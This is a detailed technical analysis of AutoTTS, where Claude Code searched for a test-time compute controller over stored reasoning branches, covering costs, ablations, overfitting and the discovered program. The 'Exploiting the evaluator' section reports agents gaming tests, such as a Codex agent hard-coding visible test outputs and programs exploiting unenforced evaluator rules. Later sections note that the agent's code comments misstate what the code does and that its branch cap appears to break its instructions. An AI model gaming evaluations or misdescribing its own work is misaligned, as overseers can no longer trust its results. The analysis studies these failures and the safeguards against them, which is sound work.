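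The figure of thirty tokens assumes that a probe can reuse the model's intermediate calculations, which are normally kept in memory while a branch is being generated. If the software discards them, the model has to reread the whole branch at every probe. For a branch of 15,000 tokens with 30 probes, this adds up to 232,500 tokens of rereading. Reading is much faster per token than writing, because the model can process many tokens at once, but the time needed to reread that many would no longer be negligible. Using a probing controller in practice would therefore require software that can pause a branch, ask for an answer, and return to the saved state.

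### What the table cost to make

Zheng and colleagues don't give the size of their stored pool in tokens, but their results allow an estimate. SC@64 generated 1,008,600 tokens per 2024 AIME problem with the smallest model and 1,025,800, 886,800 and 910,800 with the other three. The average is 958,000 tokens for 64 branches, so 128 branches take about 1.92 million. For 30 problems and four models, the total is about 230 million tokens, all generated before the search begins.

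The same calculation gives about 250 million tokens for the 2025 AIME and 270 million for HMMT, the two benchmarks used in the final test. The two extra checks, on GPQA-Diamond and with the Llama-based model, would add 260 million if they also used 128 branches per problem. That would bring the total for the whole experiment to roughly a billion stored tokens.

The reported cost of the search, $39.90, almost certainly excludes generating the branches. On the project page, Zheng and colleagues describe that as a one-time cost paid before discovery, and give $39.90 as the estimated cost of one discovery run. They also ran two variants of the search, each with one feature removed, which cost $46.40 and $30.90. These differences could come from how much Claude Code read and wrote, but not from the stored branches, since all three searches needed the same ones. The $39.90 is also plausible for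 an agent alone. Wang, Liu and colleagues, who report the agent's cost separately, paid an average of $10.30 for a similar five-round search on AIME problems with Claude Opus 4.6.

The missing cost is probably small because the models are small. By a common rule of thumb, each token takes two arithmetic operations per parameter, so the 230 million tokens would need about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A graphics processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in under five hours, and one running at a tenth of that speed would take about two days. Producing the same table for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would cost much more.

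The matching SC@64 results in the two papers suggest that the AutoTTS team reused the branches from the Parallel-Probe project instead of generating new ones. Anyone without those branches has to generate them or obtain a released copy.

Even if the table has to be built from scratch, it soon saves tokens compared with live testing. It contains as many tokens as two live runs of SC@64 over the search problems. The discovered program uses fewer tokens than SC@64, about 483,000 per search problem on its highest setting, but four live runs of it would still use as many as the whole table contains. The search tested a new controller in each of five rounds, at several values of β and with 64 draws each time.

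### What replay cannot test

The table contains a single continuation for each prefix, which rules out tree search and any other method that splits a branch partway. Adding the missing continuations would quickly enlarge the table. For a branch of 30 intervals, storing one alternative ending from each of the 29 interior cuts, with each alternative stopping at the same total length, would add 435 intervals. That would make the table more than 15 times as large, and a controller still couldn't split the alternatives.

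Methods in which branches share their findings are harder still. If one branch passes a useful lemma to another, the second branch's later text depends on the lemma and when it arrives. There are far too many possible messages to store a continuation for each. The same problem arises when a controller writes a hint or a new prompt during a run, because nobody can know beforehand what it will write.

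A table can more easily support choices from a short, fixed list. It could include a separate set of branches for each of three prompts or three temperatures, and a controller could choose among them when it opens a branch. Wang, Liu and colleagues do this with models. Their pool has 128 branches per problem from each of six Qwen3 models, and the controller picks a model for each new branch. They also store up to five rounds of self-refinement, in which the model gets feedback on its solution and tries again. They can store these rounds because each revision depends on the branch's own text and not on anything the controller writes.

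Some of the other omissions are also choices rather than limits of replay. For example, the program that generates the branches could also save the token probabilities that DeepConf needs.

Actual speed is harder to recover from stored data. The interface can report the number of tokens that must be generated in sequence, but this is only a rough guide to waiting time. Wang, Liu and colleagues also store the time each branch took to generate. They add up the times of consecutive steps and, for branches that run in parallel, count only the longest time. They call the result a replay statistic, not a measured running time. On real hardware, branches slow down as more of them share a processor, and a paused branch either occupies memory or has to be processed again when it resumes. The stored times reflect the conditions under which the branches were generated, so measuring a controller's actual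 speed requires a live run.

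## Setting the agent's task and running the search

The search ran for five rounds on the stored branches. In each round, Claude Code wrote a new controller, a script tested it on the search set (the 2024 AIME problems), and Claude Code read the results before writing the next one.

### One round

A round starts with a folder of results from earlier rounds. For each earlier controller, the folder contains its code, its accuracy and token use with each model, and a set of *execution traces*. A trace logs each step the controller took on one question, including which branches it extended, which answer was leading and why it stopped.

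The agent sees traces as well as scores because it can't tell from a score alone why a controller failed. A controller with low accuracy might be stopping too early, opening too few branches, or dropping good ones, and each fault needs a different fix. If the trace of a failed question ends with three finished branches that all gave the same wrong answer, the stopping rule is probably at fault.

After this diagnosis, the agent rewrites one Python class, `OptimalController`, in `method.py`. The file resets to a template at the start of every round, so each controller must be self-contained. The testing script runs the class at several values of β, so each controller produces a curve of accuracy against compute.

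After the last round, Zheng and colleagues choose both the controller and its β by search-set accuracy alone. Of the two settings they report in full, this rule favours β = 1, which averaged 65.2% on the search set, over β = 0.5, which averaged 63.5%. The rule therefore doesn't explain why the headline saving of about 70% comes from β = 0.5. That value is the midpoint of the range and the default in the agent's code.

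### The agent's instructions

Zheng and colleagues publish the prompt that Claude Code received at the start of each round. It gives the agent the code, results and traces of three *seed methods*, ASC, ESC and Parallel-Probe. The agent also gets ready-made functions for counting votes, weighting them and calculating ASC's confidence. Before proposing anything, the agent has to study the seeds and the latest few rounds and summarise what failed.

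Most of the other instructions are about what kind of controller the agent may write:

- **A shared ceiling.** The controller may open up to 64 branches, like the seeds. It doesn't have to use all 64, but it may not win by imposing a lower cap on itself.
- **Caution about early answers.** The prompt warns that answers from short branches may be "incorrect, unstable, or misleading" and only become accurate at sufficient depth.
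- **Adaptive width and depth.** The controller has to decide when to open branches, which ones to extend and when to stop. Opening branches selectively but then extending them all equally is "not fully sufficient".
- **Novelty.** The controller must contain a new mechanism. Small changes to the thresholds of a seed method don't count.
- **No shortcuts.** Besides the ban on correct answers and future information, the prompt rules out tricks specific to the dataset and any change to the evaluator, the data or the seeds.

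The novelty rule would have prevented the agent from submitting ASC with a better threshold, even if that had been the best available controller. But there is some evidence that staying close to a good starting point also causes problems. *Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals* (2026) describes a 400-iteration search for formulas used in quantum chemistry. One of the models, GPT 5.4, tended to return to the best seed instead of improving the program it was given. It tied for the best score on the validation data but did worse on held-out tests.

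Zheng and colleagues also tell the agent that they prefer a slightly weaker controller with fewer settings to a slightly stronger one that needs careful tuning. At the end of the round, the agent has to explain its design, what it learned from earlier attempts and how the new controller might fail.

### One number for all the settings

The strictest rule is about β. In preliminary experiments, Zheng and colleagues found that agents wrote controllers with up to ten adjustable parameters. Five rounds are far too few to explore that many, since ten parameters have 1,024 combinations even with only two possible values each. The agents drifted to extreme solutions, such as pruning very aggressively, which saved tokens on the search problems but was not a good general strategy.

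To fix this, AutoTTS lets each controller expose only one adjustable number, β. The agent writes a function that computes every internal threshold from β, and a larger β must give a larger token budget. In the final program, for example, the maximum number of branches is 4 + 60β, and the confidence required before stopping is 0.85 + 0.12β. At β = 0.5, the maximum is 34 branches and the required confidence is 0.91.

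The prompt also specifies how the controller should behave at β = 1, the top of the scale. The controller should be slow to stop on a newly formed consensus, avoid early pruning, and be able to use nearly the whole budget on an unclear question. A controller that saves tokens by stopping early at every setting would violate this rule.

However, the agent still chooses many values, even though the researchers have only one knob to tune. The final program has twelve internal settings, more than the ten that caused concern. Each is a straight-line function of β with two constants, so the agent chose 24 numbers. Zheng and colleagues encourage the agent to try different functions in a sandbox during a round and compare the resulting curves with the seeds. The agent may therefore have tested many more than five versions against the search problems. The constants it chose are mostly simple values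 like 2, 8 and 0.85, which suggests that it didn't tune them finely.

### How the five rounds went

The first controller used too few tokens and had low accuracy, even at β = 1. In the next round the agent raised the budget, and accuracy recovered. In later rounds it made smaller corrections, some cutting tokens with little loss of accuracy and others using more tokens to improve it.

The comments in the final program describe three of its predecessors. All three stopped when the current confidence, calculated by applying ASC's formula to the finished branches, was high enough.

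| Earlier controller | How it extended branches | When it opened new ones |
|---|---|---|
| IBC | One interval each | One per step |
| SCR | More intervals for branches that agreed with the leading answer | When confidence stopped rising |
| DGCC | Paused some branches that had settled | According to the gap between the top two answers |

DGCC added a second confidence check before stopping. The final program instead smooths the confidence over several steps, so that a brief spike can't end the run. Its comments number the three predecessors as rounds 1 to 3. The project page from Zheng and colleagues labels the final program's code as turn 5, so one round is unaccounted for.

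The project page replays a geometry problem from the 2025 AIME. According to the paper, the search did not use that exam, so the replay is presumably a later illustration.

The whole search cost $39.87 and took 160 minutes, or about $8 and 32 minutes per round. Zheng and colleagues didn't test how much the agent gained by working in sequence, which would mean comparing their final controller with the best of five unconnected drafts. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) finds that independent attempts can often match evolutionary search, in which new programs build on earlier ones, with a fraction of the tokens. But Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, found that in longer searches, building on earlier work clearly helped. They tested agents on past data-science competitions. After 72 hours, agents that built on a shared pool of programs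 placed at the 76th percentile on average, compared with the 65th for agents that started afresh each time.

### Removing the knob and the traces

Zheng and colleagues repeated the search without the single knob and then without the traces. The results below are averages over the four Qwen3 models, and the two columns just before the cost column cover all three benchmarks.

| Version | AIME 2024 (search set) | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Average accuracy | Average tokens | Search cost |
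|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 65.2% | 57.6% | 36.5% | 53.1% | 575,500 | $39.90 |
| Without the knob | 60.7% | 54.4% | 31.9% | 49.0% | 93,300 | $46.40 |
| Without traces | 64.0% | 56.7% | 34.1% | 51.6% | 824,300 | $30.90 |

The 53.1% and 49.0% averages both include the search set, although the paper's text describes them as held-out results. On the two held-out benchmarks alone, the full method scored 47.1%, the version without the knob 43.2% and the version without traces 45.4%.

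The search without traces produced a controller that was less accurate on every benchmark than the full method's controller and used 43% more tokens. ASC, which the agent had as a seed, averaged 51.3% with about 479,000 tokens, so this controller used far more tokens than ASC but was barely more accurate. The table has only one setting for each version, and a lower β might have reduced the controller's token use without much loss of accuracy. But the full method's controller averaged 51.4% with 308,000 tokens at β = 0.5. To match that, the controller from the search without traces would have had to use over 60% fewer tokens and lose almost no accuracy.

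Another study also suggests that records of past failures help. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared list of errors and fixes from all branches of a search. Across 90 runs on nine data-science tasks, the number of gold-medal results rose from 22 to 38. Their list covered programming errors, though, while the AutoTTS traces are mainly useful for finding flaws in a strategy that runs without errors.

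### Did the version without the knob overfit?

Zheng and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy without the knob to overfitting. They say the extra freedom let the agent find pruning and stopping thresholds that happened to work on the search set but failed elsewhere.

This controller trailed the full method by 4.5 points on the search set, 3.2 on the 2025 AIME and 4.6 on HMMT, so its disadvantage was about the same on all three. An overfitted controller should instead do well on the search set and lose its advantage on new problems.

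Self-consistency provides another check, because SC@64 involves no search and can't overfit. Its accuracy was 18.4 points lower on the held-out benchmarks than on the 2024 AIME because the held-out problems were harder for these models. The version without the knob dropped by 17.6 points and the full method by 18.1, both slightly less than SC@64.

A simpler explanation is that the agent found an operating point that uses far fewer tokens. The controller without the knob used 84% fewer tokens than the full method, or roughly as many as six complete branches use. It used 91% fewer tokens than SC@64 and was only 2.3 points less accurate. The formal objective subtracts a penalty γ for each interval, so this controller would score higher than the full method's β = 1 setting whenever γ is above about 0.00004.

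A fair test would compare the two at equal token use, by lowering β until the full method also used about 93,000 tokens. In the published figures, going from β = 1 to β = 0.5 cut the full method's tokens by 46% and its accuracy by 1.7 points. If accuracy kept falling at that rate each time token use halved, it would be roughly 48% at 93,000 tokens, a point below the version without the knob. This estimate extrapolates too far from two settings to show whether the knob makes the controller better or worse at a given number of tokens, and the ablation doesn't settle that either.

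The knob clearly lets one program serve several budgets. It may also have worked for a reason that has little to do with the number of parameters. The instructions about β include the demand for caution at β = 1, so if Zheng and colleagues removed those instructions along with the knob, the agent lost an explicit reason to use more compute.

The average also hides possible overfitting in the full method. On the search set, its controller at β = 1 beat SC@64 by 3.5 points with Qwen3-4B and 5.4 points with Qwen3-8B. On the held-out benchmarks, it led by only 0.4 points with Qwen3-4B and trailed by 0.1 with Qwen3-8B. With Qwen3-1.7B, it went from 2.1 points behind on the search set to 6.3 ahead on the held-out benchmarks. Each benchmark has 30 problems, so it is hard to tell overfitting from differences between the problem sets.

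Another weakness of all these comparisons is that each version appears to have been searched for only once, since Zheng and colleagues give one result and one cost for each. An agent that starts again from the same files may write a quite different controller. Au and colleagues ran each condition with ten random seeds, and on one task, one of their agents scored 0.790 with a standard deviation of 0.067. The average improvement on that task was 0.016, too small to detect from one run of each version. Ten searches for each of the three AutoTTS versions would cost about $1,170.

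### Overfitting in similar searches

The closest parallel to AutoTTS is a small experiment in *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), where a coding agent also wrote programs and tested them on stored results. The programs had to select 32 tasks from a benchmark of 107 and use them to predict a model's score on the full set. The agent had results from six models, and its only feedback was its prediction error on them. Over 34 candidate programs, this error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the agent had no access to, the error did not improve, going from 3.90 to 4.00.

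*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reports a more reassuring result with Claude Code. Agents developed machine-learning models on eight datasets and received a validation score for each attempt. Scores on held-out data closely followed the validation scores, even in runs with several hundred attempts. The agents did just as well when told only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best.

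Their explanation is that good strategies are short. They had another agent compress each strategy into a 32-token description, then gave it to a new agent that had the training data but not the validation set. The new agent matched the original to within 5% at 38 of 41 points in the searches. An advantage from quirks of the validation data would not fit into such a short description.

To check this, they deliberately caused overfitting by giving agents the validation examples and telling them to maximise the score by any means. The validation result was then more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 points. Fresh agents with 128-token descriptions failed to reproduce the validation result at all of these 38 points, and at only six of the other 64.

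Data size probably explains much of the difference between these two experiments. Bertran and colleagues had at least 5,000 validation examples for most of their tasks, while the agent in *cua-speedrun* was fitting the results of six models. AutoTTS, with 30 problems and four models, is much closer to *cua-speedrun*.

A standard bound that Bertran and colleagues use makes this more precise. Suppose someone tests *M* programs, all fixed in advance, on *n* independent problems. With 95% probability, the measured accuracy of every program is within

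√(ln(2*M* / 0.05) / 2*n*)

of its true accuracy. With 30 problems, this is 25 percentage points for one program and 30 for five. The bound is a worst case, and comparing two programs on the same problems is more precise. Still, the small number of problems contributes much more uncertainty than a choice among five fixed programs would.

But the agent wrote each AutoTTS program after reading detailed traces of the search problems, and it could have written a vast number of different programs in response. The traces involve a trade-off because they help the agent diagnose faults but also give it much more information about the 30 problems than a score would.

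Some apparent overfitting is noise. Earlier work found that research agents' test performance fell as they searched for longer, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues reproduced this when agents chose their own data splits and reported their own scores. A lucky split could then make a poor program look like the best so far. The decline disappeared when the researchers fixed the splits, hid the labels and did the scoring outside the agent's workspace. AutoTTS avoids the problem of lucky splits by testing every controller on the same stored branches.

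### Exploiting the evaluator

Agents can also raise a score without solving the task. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether those features worked together. Claude Code passed nearly all the visible tests but scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones.

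In one case, an agent using OpenAI's Codex had to write a compiler. It stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table and looked them up, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Such deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the gap between visible and hidden scores came from features that worked alone but failed when combined, and longer searches didn't reliably close it.

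Other exploits break rules that the evaluator doesn't enforce. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that choose which of a model's stored calculations to keep when memory is short. The evaluator never checked that the programs kept the permitted number, and the search found programs that exploited this. In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a program that had to balance work among a model's specialised parts, known as experts, achieved an excellent balance by giving 97% of them no weight. A user of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system, reports in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) that the system created a new kind of list and redefined its "length".

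A perfect score can be a warning sign. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports a search for better software to guide a code-writing model. One version scored 100 on 30 security tasks, compared with a combined score of 46.7 for the original, but the code it produced was not secure.

The program published in AutoTTS doesn't contain the answers to the 30 search problems, which would be the most obvious exploit. It gets all its information by opening branches and extending them. But the ban on using correct answers seems to depend on the agent obeying it. The prompt directs the agent to read the data loader and evaluation script, and it encourages sandbox tests of accuracy, which require something that scores the answers. The 2024 AIME answers are also public, so Claude may have learned them in training.

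The method for counting compute also had a weakness. Zheng and colleagues warn the agent that it changes how compute is counted if it mixes the functions that extend a branch step by step with the one that runs a whole branch. They ask it to use only one kind unless it has a reason to mix them. The final program uses only the step-by-step functions, so this doesn't affect its results.

Feedback can leak answers. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), Claude and Codex wrote programs to process recordings of Quran recitation. The failure report in the first study included the expected outputs, which an agent could copy into its program. For a second study, the experimenters removed these outputs, held back some data and told the agents that memorising examples would not help. In all three Claude runs, the error was still 1.6 to 2 times as high on the held-out data as on the rest. An AutoTTS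 trace can't directly reveal the correct answer, because the controller that writes the trace never has access to that answer. But if the agent also learns whether the controller was right, it can work out the answer to any question the controller got right.

### Safeguards that work

The most effective safeguard is to put the scoring where the agent can't change it. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), an agent may read traces and even expected answers, because it needs them to diagnose failures, but it can write only to its own workspace and the program it is improving. The scoring code runs elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues hide the answers as well. *From Pareto to Preference*, the later project with an overlapping team, also uses a separate evaluator.

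Limiting the agent's edits also helps reduce exploits. *Let the Barbarians In* found that exploits were more frequent and more subtle when a model could rewrite a whole file than when it made targeted changes. It also recommends penalising long programs, because a table of memorised answers makes a program longer. AutoTTS confines the agent to one class but lets it rewrite all of that class, and the final program is several hundred lines long.

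Another option is to have a second agent inspect each program. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) does this in its Vesper system, which doesn't let programs that exploit the evaluator serve as starting points for later ones. Otherwise, a single exploit with an inflated score could dominate the rest of the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that a critique agent reviewing the setup before AlphaEvolve runs caught many common loopholes, but that exploits still often emerged.

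Some rules can become automatic tests. The team behind the memory-saving programs added a check on the number of items kept, corrected the programs and ran the evaluation again. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends property tests, which generate thousands of inputs to find any that break a rule that should always hold. For AutoTTS, such a test could check whether token use ever falls when β rises, which the prompt forbids. More tests don't always help, though. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 to 9 points for a database but grew by 25 points for the compiler.

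None of these measures prevents a search from favouring a program that was lucky on a small set of problems. To guard against this, Hambardzumyan and colleagues use one dataset for feedback during the search, another to choose the final program and a third to test it. AutoTTS has a separate test set but uses the same 30 problems for feedback and for choosing the final program. Another year's AIME could serve as a selection set, which would take roughly 230 million tokens for the four models.

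## The discovered algorithm, step by step

Zheng and colleagues named Claude Code's final program the Confidence Momentum Controller (CMC) and published its full code. The program starts with a few branches, opens more as it goes, and can stop branches before they finish. None of the four human-designed methods uses this combination. VentureBeat describes CMC as a drop-in replacement for other controllers, though it works only with software that can probe a branch partway through.

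Zheng and colleagues credit the program with four "non-obvious" mechanisms. The program stops when a smoothed measure of confidence is high and not falling, opens branches when confidence stalls, gives extra steps to branches that agree with the leading answer, and drops a branch only after long disagreement. A line-by-line reading of the code supports only part of this description. The test for falling confidence almost never affects when the program stops, and on questions that need long reasoning, the program opens branches on a fixed schedule.

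### The main loop

In the pseudocode below, the *leader* is the most common answer among the branches that have finished. *Confidence* is ASC's estimate of the probability that the leader would keep its majority, and it is zero until a branch finishes.

```
open the initial branches, one interval each
smoothed = 0

repeat in rounds:
    calculate confidence from the finished branches
    move smoothed toward confidence

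    if the warm-up is over and there is a leader:
        count how many rounds in a row each running branch
            has disagreed with the leader
        drop branches that have reached the patience limit,
            but keep at least two running

    extend each running branch by one interval, or by more
        if the warm-up is over and it agrees with the leader

    recalculate the leader and confidence
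    move smoothed toward confidence again
    trend = smoothed now - smoothed at the start of the window

    if the warm-up is over, enough branches have finished,
       smoothed is high enough and trend is not too negative:
        return the leader

    if no branches are running:
        leave the loop

    if half the warm-up is over, smoothed is still too low to stop,
       trend is flat or falling and the cap allows it:
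        open more branches

return the most common finished answer
```

In this loop, the program uses interim answers only to decide whether a running branch agrees with the leader. It doesn't count them as votes unless the run ends before any branch has finished, in which case it takes a vote over the latest interim answers.

The order of the last two checks matters when branches are short. If every branch finishes before the program can open more, the loop ends at once. At β = 0.5, this happens when all five initial branches finish within 2,500 tokens. The program then returns the result of a plain vote among the five, even if the votes are split two, two and one. At β = 1, it does the same with eight branches that finish within 3,500 tokens. Branches in the main experiment averaged 14,000 to 20,000 tokens, so this probably happened rarely, but it could happen often on tasks with shorter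 reasoning.

### The settings

The table gives the program's twelve internal settings at three values of β. The program rounds the counts to whole numbers.

| Setting | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial branches | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Maximum branches | 4 | 34 | 64 |
| Warm-up (rounds) | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Smoothing weight | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Smoothed confidence needed to stop | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
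| Finished branches needed to stop | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Window for measuring the trend (rounds) | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Largest fall that still allows a stop | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| Largest rise that still allows new branches | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| New branches per round | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Intervals per round for agreeing branches | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Patience before dropping a branch (rounds) | 3 | 8 | 12 |

The maximum number of branches has a large effect on token use. At β = 0.5, running all 34 branches to the end would use 47% fewer tokens than SC@64, so the cap alone could account for much of the reported saving of about 70%. The cap, which is below 64 unless β = 1, appears to conflict with the agent's instructions not to win by restricting itself to fewer than 64 branches.

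### An easy question at β = 0.5

Suppose four of the first five branches finish at 8,000 tokens with the same answer. The remaining branches each need 12,000 tokens, and their interim answers agree with that answer.

| Round | What happens | Branches opened so far | Smoothed confidence at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The five initial branches advance one interval per round | 5 | 0 |
| 4–14 | The program also opens two branches per round | 27 | 0 |
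| 15 | Four branches finish with the same answer | 27 | 0.48 |
| 16 | The other branches advance two intervals each | 27 | 0.85 |
| 17 | They advance two more, and the program stops | 27 | 0.94 |

Four unanimous answers give a confidence of 0.969, but the smoothed value starts at zero and takes time to catch up. The smoothing weight of 0.5 means that each update covers half the remaining distance:

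new smoothed value = 0.5 × old smoothed value + 0.5 × confidence.

The program normally updates this value twice a round, before and after it extends the branches. In round 15 only the second update has any effect, because the branches finish between the two. The values are 0.48 in round 15, 0.73 and 0.85 in round 16, and 0.908 and 0.94 in round 17. The program checks the value against the threshold of 0.91 only after the second update of a round, so it stops at 0.94.

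The run uses 163,000 tokens. Only 32,000 of these come from the four finished branches, and the other 23 branches don't count in the vote. If ASC had drawn the same four branches first, it would have stopped there and used 32,000 tokens, but it would have generated them one after another. CMC would generate only 10,000 tokens in sequence if software ran all the branches of a round in parallel.

CMC can therefore use several times as many tokens as ASC on an easy question. This is likely one reason ASC used slightly fewer tokens than CMC at this setting with Qwen3-4B, whose answers often agree. CMC saves tokens on questions where the answers keep disagreeing, because ASC may complete all 64 branches while CMC at β = 0.5 opens at most 34.

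### Stopping on smoothed confidence

CMC's confidence changes only when a branch finishes, so it spikes briefly when a few branches have finished with the same answer and others are about to finish with different ones. Smoothing guards against these spikes by giving the other branches a little time to finish.

At β = 0.5, this delay is two rounds after four unanimous branches finish together. At β = 1, it is six rounds after five unanimous branches finish together, if no others finish in the meantime. A typical branch runs for about 30 intervals, so a two-round delay gives dissenting branches time to finish only if they were nearly done. Waiting can also use many tokens. If 30 running branches agree with the leader at β = 0.5, each round uses 30,000 tokens, about as many as two complete branches.

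Once the smoothed value has caught up, the rule is close to ASC's. The table gives the smallest number of votes the leader needs before each method can stop.

| Votes for the runner-up | CMC at β = 0.5 | ASC | CMC at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

The moderate setting is therefore somewhat less strict than ASC when there is disagreement, and the top setting is slightly stricter.

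The trend test adds very little to this because it can almost never block a stop. At β = 1, smoothed confidence can reach 0.97 only after five branches have finished, which is also the number needed to stop. After the warm-up, the program stops the first time confidence reaches that level, so all the earlier values in the window are lower and the trend must be upward. Zheng and colleagues write that CMC stops only if the trend is "non-negative", but the code allows a fall of up to 0.025 at β = 0.5 and 0.01 at β = 1.

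There is a narrow exception at β = 0.5, where the trend test can block a stop while the smoothed confidence is between 0.91 and 0.9125. Three unanimous branches give a confidence of 0.9375, which is above the threshold, but the program needs four finished branches to stop. The test can therefore block a stop if the smoothed confidence gets close to 0.9375 and later branches disagree. At either setting, the test could also matter just after the warm-up if enough branches had already finished, which requires branches of at most 3,500 tokens at β = 0.5 or 5,500 at β = 1.

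In practice, the stopping rule is ASC's confidence test with a short delay and a minimum number of finished branches. Removing the trend test would change almost no runs.

### Opening branches when confidence stalls

Zheng and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which rising confidence holds back new branches and stalled or falling confidence triggers them. The code contains this loop, but the loop can't operate until a branch finishes.

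Before then, confidence is zero in every round, which the program treats as a stall. At β = 0.5, the program opens two branches per round from round 4 onward and reaches its cap of 34 branches in round 18, when the initial branches are 9,500 tokens long. At β = 1, it opens four per round from round 6 onward and reaches 64 in round 19, when the initial branches are 10,000 tokens long.

If no branch finishes within 10,000 tokens, the program opens all of its branches, however hard the question is for the model. It does this even if the interim answers have been unanimous from the start. This was probably common in the experiment because the average branch was much longer than 10,000 tokens, although some branches on easy questions would have finished sooner. The agent's instructions warned against "mostly fixed probing schedules".

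The feedback loop can be misleading when a branch finishes early, because a single finished branch raises confidence from zero to 0.75 whether its answer is right or wrong. The program treats this rise as rapid progress and, if no other branch finishes, opens no new branches for six rounds at β = 0.5 and 13 rounds at β = 1.

That pause can continue even when the next branch disagrees. Suppose that at β = 0.5 the first branch finishes in round 11, and a second finishes in round 13 with a different answer. Confidence falls to 0.5. But the program compares the current smoothed value with the one from four rounds earlier, which was still zero, so it counts this as a rise and opens no new branches until round 16.

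The loop works as described only if the first branches finish early and the initial jump has left the window. After that, a stall or fall leads to more branches, up to the cap.

### Extra steps for branches that agree

After the warm-up, a branch whose interim answer matches the leader advances two intervals per round at β = 0.5 and three at β = 1, while other branches advance one. Below β = 0.25, every branch advances one.

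These bursts favour whichever answer took the lead first. If an agreeing branch doesn't switch answers, it finishes sooner, and its vote for the leader arrives before the votes of branches that disagree. The bursts also give the branch more chances to switch, which would count as evidence against the leader. This partly supports VentureBeat's explanation that they are a way to "quickly verify" the leading answer.

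In the program's comments, Claude Code lists "probe-age priority scheduling" as a new feature. Before each round of extensions, the program sorts the running branches so that those it has extended most often come first. This sorting can't change how many tokens the run uses or how far each branch gets, because every branch gets its full allotment and the round has no overall budget that could run out partway through the list. At most, it could affect which of two tied answers the program picks, because it changes the order in which finished answers are recorded.

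The comments also describe three classes of branch: *aligned* branches agree with the leader, *deviant* ones disagree, and *neutral* ones have no leader to compare with or are still in the warm-up. But either all the branches are neutral or none are, and a neutral branch advances one interval per round, just like a deviant one. Removing the sorting and the neutral label leaves a rule that gives agreeing branches more steps, which Claude Code's second controller already had, according to the comments.

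### Dropping branches after long disagreement

At β = 0.5, the program drops a running branch in its eighth consecutive round of disagreement with the leader, and at β = 1, in its twelfth. One round of agreement resets the count. These limits are similar to those Zheng, Huang and colleagues tested for Parallel-Probe.

Parallel-Probe and CMC differ mainly in what they count as disagreement. Parallel-Probe compares each branch with the current majority of interim answers, which may all be premature. CMC uses only finished answers, so it can't drop a branch until at least one has finished. It also always keeps at least two branches running. This protects against discarding every branch on weak evidence, but if the last two are both wandering, CMC has to run them to the end unless the stopping rule takes effect first.

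Dropping a branch also removes its vote, even if the branch was about to finish, because the final count includes only finished branches.

### A question that CMC gets wrong

The counting question used earlier to compare the human-designed methods shows how these rules interact. Forty of its 64 branches switch from 54 to the right answer, 72, at 10,000 tokens and finish at 16,000. Sixteen finish at 12,000 tokens with the wrong answer, 54, and the other eight reason aimlessly for much longer.

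Suppose CMC runs at β = 0.5 and opens the branches in the same order as ASC, with the remaining branches following in similar proportions. No branch finishes before 12,000 tokens, so all 34 are open by round 18.

The first branch finishes in round 23 with the answer 54. This becomes the leading answer, and the branches that agree with it start to advance two intervals per round. A second branch finishes with 54 in round 25, and two more in round 27. The smoothed confidence at the end of each round rises from 0.38 in round 23 to 0.66, 0.79, 0.85 and then 0.92 in round 27. The program then stops and returns 54, having used about 357,000 tokens.

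By then, 14 of the unfinished branches have switched to 72, but their answers don't count. Waiting for the earliest of them to finish in round 31 would not have helped. They had disagreed with the leader since round 24, so the program would have dropped them in round 31, one interval before they finished.

The extra steps contributed to the mistake. If every branch had advanced at the same speed, the fourth vote for 54 would have arrived in round 31 instead of round 27. At the top setting, β = 1, the program still returns the wrong answer, 54, in round 29, two rounds before the first branch could finish with 72.

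Parallel-Probe also returned 54 on this question, but it did so because it relied on interim answers that were about to change. CMC waits for finished answers, but its error comes from counting votes in the order branches finish, which gives shorter branches more influence. ASC avoids this error because it runs its branches one at a time.

If the lengths were reversed, so that right branches finished at 12,000 tokens and wrong ones at 16,000, CMC would return 72 in round 25. Its rules can therefore help or hurt on a given question, depending partly on whether right or wrong reasoning tends to be shorter.

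### Comments that contradict the code

Some of Claude Code's comments describe the opposite of a setting's actual effect. The clearest case is the threshold for opening branches, which falls from 0.04 at β = 0 to 0.01 at β = 1. The program opens branches when the trend is at or below this threshold, so the condition is harder to meet at high β. But according to the comment, at high β the program opens branches "even when confidence is growing moderately".

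The window length has a similar problem. It sets only how far back the trend calculation goes, and the smoothing calculation doesn't use it. But Claude Code wrote in a comment that a longer window gives the smoothed confidence "more inertia", meaning that it responds more slowly to new evidence. At high β, the longer window delays new branches because the trend calculation includes the jump from the first finished branch for longer.

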